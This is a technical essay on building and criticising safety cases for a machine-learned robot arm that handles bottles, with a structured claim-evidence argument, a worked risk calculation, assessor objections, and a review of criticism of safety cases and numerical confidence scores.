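Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, recommends keeping the risk argument separate from the confidence argument, which explains why a piece of evidence deserves trust, and the operational argument, which covers what must remain true while people use the system. Mixing the three makes it hard for readers to find the reasons the system is safe.

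The argument also has to cover more than the policy. In Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, an AMLAS argument about a model is one part of a case for the whole system. The bottle arm's argument therefore includes the scanner, the monitor and the staff:

- Claim 1: The bottle arm is acceptably safe to work in the packing room.
  - Context: "Acceptably safe" means fewer than 1 hazardous event per 1,000 attempts in actual use, with a separate and much stricter limit for blows to people.
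  - Context: The claim covers one version of the policy, with its monitor and the scanner switched on.
  - Assumption: Nobody attacks the arm deliberately. The managers need records of who can reach its computer and cameras.
  - Strategy: Consider attempts inside the operating domain, attempts outside it and blows to people separately.
  - Claim 2: Inside the operating domain, the arm causes no more than 1 hazardous event per 1,000 attempts.
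    - Evidence: 2,995 random attempts without an event.
    - Evidence: Perturbed trials and searches, with a record of how the team dealt with each dangerous failure.
    - Confidence claim 2a: The list of hazards is complete enough. Evidence: a functional failure analysis and a software hazard study like those of the AID project, and reports of near misses.
    - Confidence claim 2b: The random attempts match real use. Evidence: a year of site records of light, bottle types and camera aim.
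    - Confidence claim 2c: The testers noticed every hazardous event. Evidence: staged falls, all of which the shelf camera detected.
  - Claim 3: Attempts outside the operating domain add little risk.
    - Claim 3a: They are rare. Evidence: logs of crate position, camera aim and light.
    - Claim 3b: The monitor stops most of them. Evidence: staged attempts with the crate moved or the camera turned too far.
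    - Claim 3c: The ones it misses often end without harm. Evidence: the same staged attempts with the monitor off and nobody nearby.
    - Claim 3d: Stopping is safe. Evidence: test stops, including power cuts, at every stage of the task.
  - Claim 4: Blows to people stay within their own limit.
    - Evidence: the scanner's reliability certificate, measured stopping distances, and tests showing that the speed limit holds whatever the policy commands.
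    - Confidence claim 4a: No single fault can make the policy swing at someone and disable the scanner. Evidence: separate power supplies and tests with voltage dips.
  - Operational claim 5: Claims 2 to 4 remain true in use. Evidence: rules for repeating tests after a change, continuing logs, and a named person with the authority to stop the arm.

Sensitivity measurements, which can't limit a rate, belong in a confidence argument that explains why the team chose the perturbed trials under Claim 2.

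### Adding up the risk

Whether the arm meets the first limit in Claim 1 depends on the figures behind Claims 2 and 3. Suppose 98% of attempts take place inside the operating domain, where at most 0.001 of them end in a hazardous event. The other 2% take place outside it, perhaps because someone has left the crate in the wrong place. The monitor misses 10% of those, and 30% of the ones it misses end in a hazardous event (all figures are invented). The total is

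0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.00098 + 0.0006 ≈ 0.0016

The arm meets its limit inside the domain, but the deployment as a whole exceeds it, with 1.6 events per 1,000 attempts. The one attempt in 50 that takes place outside the domain accounts for 38% of the risk. By the managers' earlier reasoning, the arm would cause 1.6 cuts per million attempts, but they were willing to accept only one. A report covering only the 2,995 attempts would show that the arm had passed and leave out the risk outside the domain.

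The table shows how far each number would have to fall, on its own, to bring the total down to 0.001.

| Number | Now | Needed | What that would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous events inside the domain | 0.001 | 0.00041 | About 7,300 attempts without an event, or 122 hours |
| Share of attempts outside the domain | 2% | 0% | Preventing every such attempt |
| Share of those that the monitor misses | 10% | 0.33% | A far better monitor, and about 900 staged attempts without a miss |
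| Hazardous events when it misses | 30% | 1% | Redesigning the arm or the shelf |

The share of attempts outside the domain is the easiest number to improve, but reducing it is not enough unless it reaches zero. Each of those attempts has a 3% chance of a hazardous event, even with the monitor, and the figure inside the domain is exactly 0.001, so any attempts outside it keep the average above 0.001. Suppose three-quarters of these attempts involve a misplaced crate. A switch under the crate's marked place, which lets the arm start only when the crate is pressing on it, would cut the share from 2% to about 0.5% and the average to 0.00115.

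The team could close the remaining gap by extending its clean run from 2,995 attempts to 3,523, which takes about nine more hours. If no event occurs, the bound inside the domain falls to 0.00085 and the total to just under 0.001. Extending the run is legitimate here because the arm has to complete all 3,523 attempts without an event to meet the stricter bound.

That leaves almost no margin, and the sum assumes that stopping never causes harm. If one stop in 100 tipped over a bottle, the total would rise above the limit again. The 30% figure also needs support from staged attempts. Without that evidence, the cautious value is 100%, which would put the original total at about 3 per 1,000.

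### Objections an assessor should raise

Hawkins distinguishes between evidence that a claim is false and reasons to doubt that the evidence supports it. A log with 50 fallen bottles in 10,000 ordinary attempts would be strong evidence that Claim 2 is false. If all 2,995 attempts turned out to have taken place in June, Claim 2 might still be true, but the team would no longer have shown it. Since its third version, the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *GSN Community Standard* (2021) has included a way to draw such challenges next to the claims they concern.

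An assessor of the bottle arm should raise at least these:

| Objection | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| The mix of test conditions doesn't match real use | Site records covering a full year, and the bound recalculated for other plausible mixes |
| Nobody has validated the simulator | Real and simulated attempts compared pair by pair, and real attempts alone for rare events |
| The engineers have retrained the policy since the tests | A digital fingerprint of the tested weights that matches the installed file, or a new set of random attempts |
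| The developers used the test conditions to tune the policy | A dated record showing that other people drew the conditions after the weights were final |
| The list of hazards is incomplete | An independent review, and incident reports from similar robots elsewhere |
| The monitor's builders chose the faults used to test it | Results on faults that somebody else chose |
| The ordinary software around the policy contains errors | An automated analysis of the code, and a check that the right weights loaded |

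Tuning on test conditions can be hard to spot. The University of York's *Verification of the learned model* requires test data to be separate from training data, but separate recordings may not be enough for a robot, because two attempts on the same morning with the same crate are nearly identical. Engineers can also tune a policy without training it on the test data, by keeping the version that does best in the test conditions.

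The last objection in the table is easy to forget when concentrating on the network. Bloomfield and colleagues analysed the code of YOLO, a widely used program for detecting objects in images, and found memory leaks, possible divisions by zero and missing checks that could allow it to load incorrect but plausible weights. Laboratory robustness tests wouldn't reveal a loading error that occurred only when the arm restarted on site.

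Hawkins gives developers five ways to respond to a challenge. They can show that it is mistaken, change the system or the argument, add a confidence argument, add an operational argument, or monitor for the problem in use. In his example, the safety case for an insulin pump lists three hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. Experience with earlier pumps shows that the materials can also cause allergic reactions, so the developers add this as a fourth hazard, with a claim about it. They also set up a way for users to report new hazards, because the original list may have missed others too.

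### Criticism of safety cases

The most serious criticism is that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, says researchers have shown that producing a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible. Hawkins replies that developers should look for challenges to each claim as they write it and record them, and that people outside the project should then review the argument. This is sensible advice, but he illustrates it only with the simplified pump example and offers no measurements showing that it reduces bias. For the bottle arm, the hidden verification plan and the planted faults described earlier may do more to reduce bias, because their results don't depend on the developers'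 willingness to doubt themselves.

Critics also object that engineers write safety cases after finishing the design, when it is too late to change much. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins deny that this always happens, though they accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern. Hawkins nevertheless lists late safety cases among the weaknesses of current practice.

A related complaint is that safety cases turn into paperwork. Both sides cite the loss of a British military Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. According to MIT's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, the accident report blamed safety cases for a "culture of paper safety". Hawkins quotes the same report's conclusion that the aircraft would not have been lost if its safety case had been prepared with proper skill and care. That conclusion supports better safety cases rather than none, but it also shows how much harm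 a bad one can do when people rely on it. One way to tell whether a safety case is more than paperwork is to ask what changed because of it, and the bottle arm's managers could point to the crate switch.

There is little evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. Nancy Leveson, a prominent critic, wrote that some industries that adopted them, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* calls this a "bold statement". A comparison between industries can't separate the effect of safety cases from the danger of the work. But Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, acknowledge that industries have adopted them because they seem sensible, not because of conclusive evidence that they work.

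A numerical confidence score can make a safety argument seem more precise than it is. Some researchers have proposed formulas that turn an assessor's opinion of each piece of evidence into a score for confidence in the whole argument. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined 12 of these techniques for NASA and found examples in which nine of them gave implausible results.

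One technique gave an argument about 21 hazards a score of 0.80 when all the evidence was good. When the evidence for one hazard was very bad, the score fell only to 0.77, and the technique still rated the argument acceptable. Graydon and Holloway then merged 19 of the other hazards into one, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, and the score fell to 0.08. With another technique, confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90% to 86% when confidence that the hazard list was complete dropped from 99.9% to 0.1%.

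Graydon and Holloway also consider the reply that a technique could be accurate in most cases and fail only in unusual ones, but showing this would take experiments, which hardly any of the proposals include. Supporters might also say that assessors need some way to measure confidence. Graydon and Holloway answer that an unproven number can be riskier than a judgement in words because readers trust it more.

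The inputs to the bottle arm's sum, by contrast, are frequencies that testers can measure, but the sum can also give false precision. If the managers know only that between 1% and 4% of attempts fall outside the operating domain, the original total lies between 1.3 and 2.2 events per 1,000. They should report that range, all of which is above the limit. They also should not claim 95% confidence in the total just because each of its four inputs has a 95% bound, since the chance that at least one bound is wrong could be as high as 20%. To be 95% confident that all four are right, the team would need 98.75% confidence in each, which raises the required number of attempts without an event from 2,995 to 4,380.
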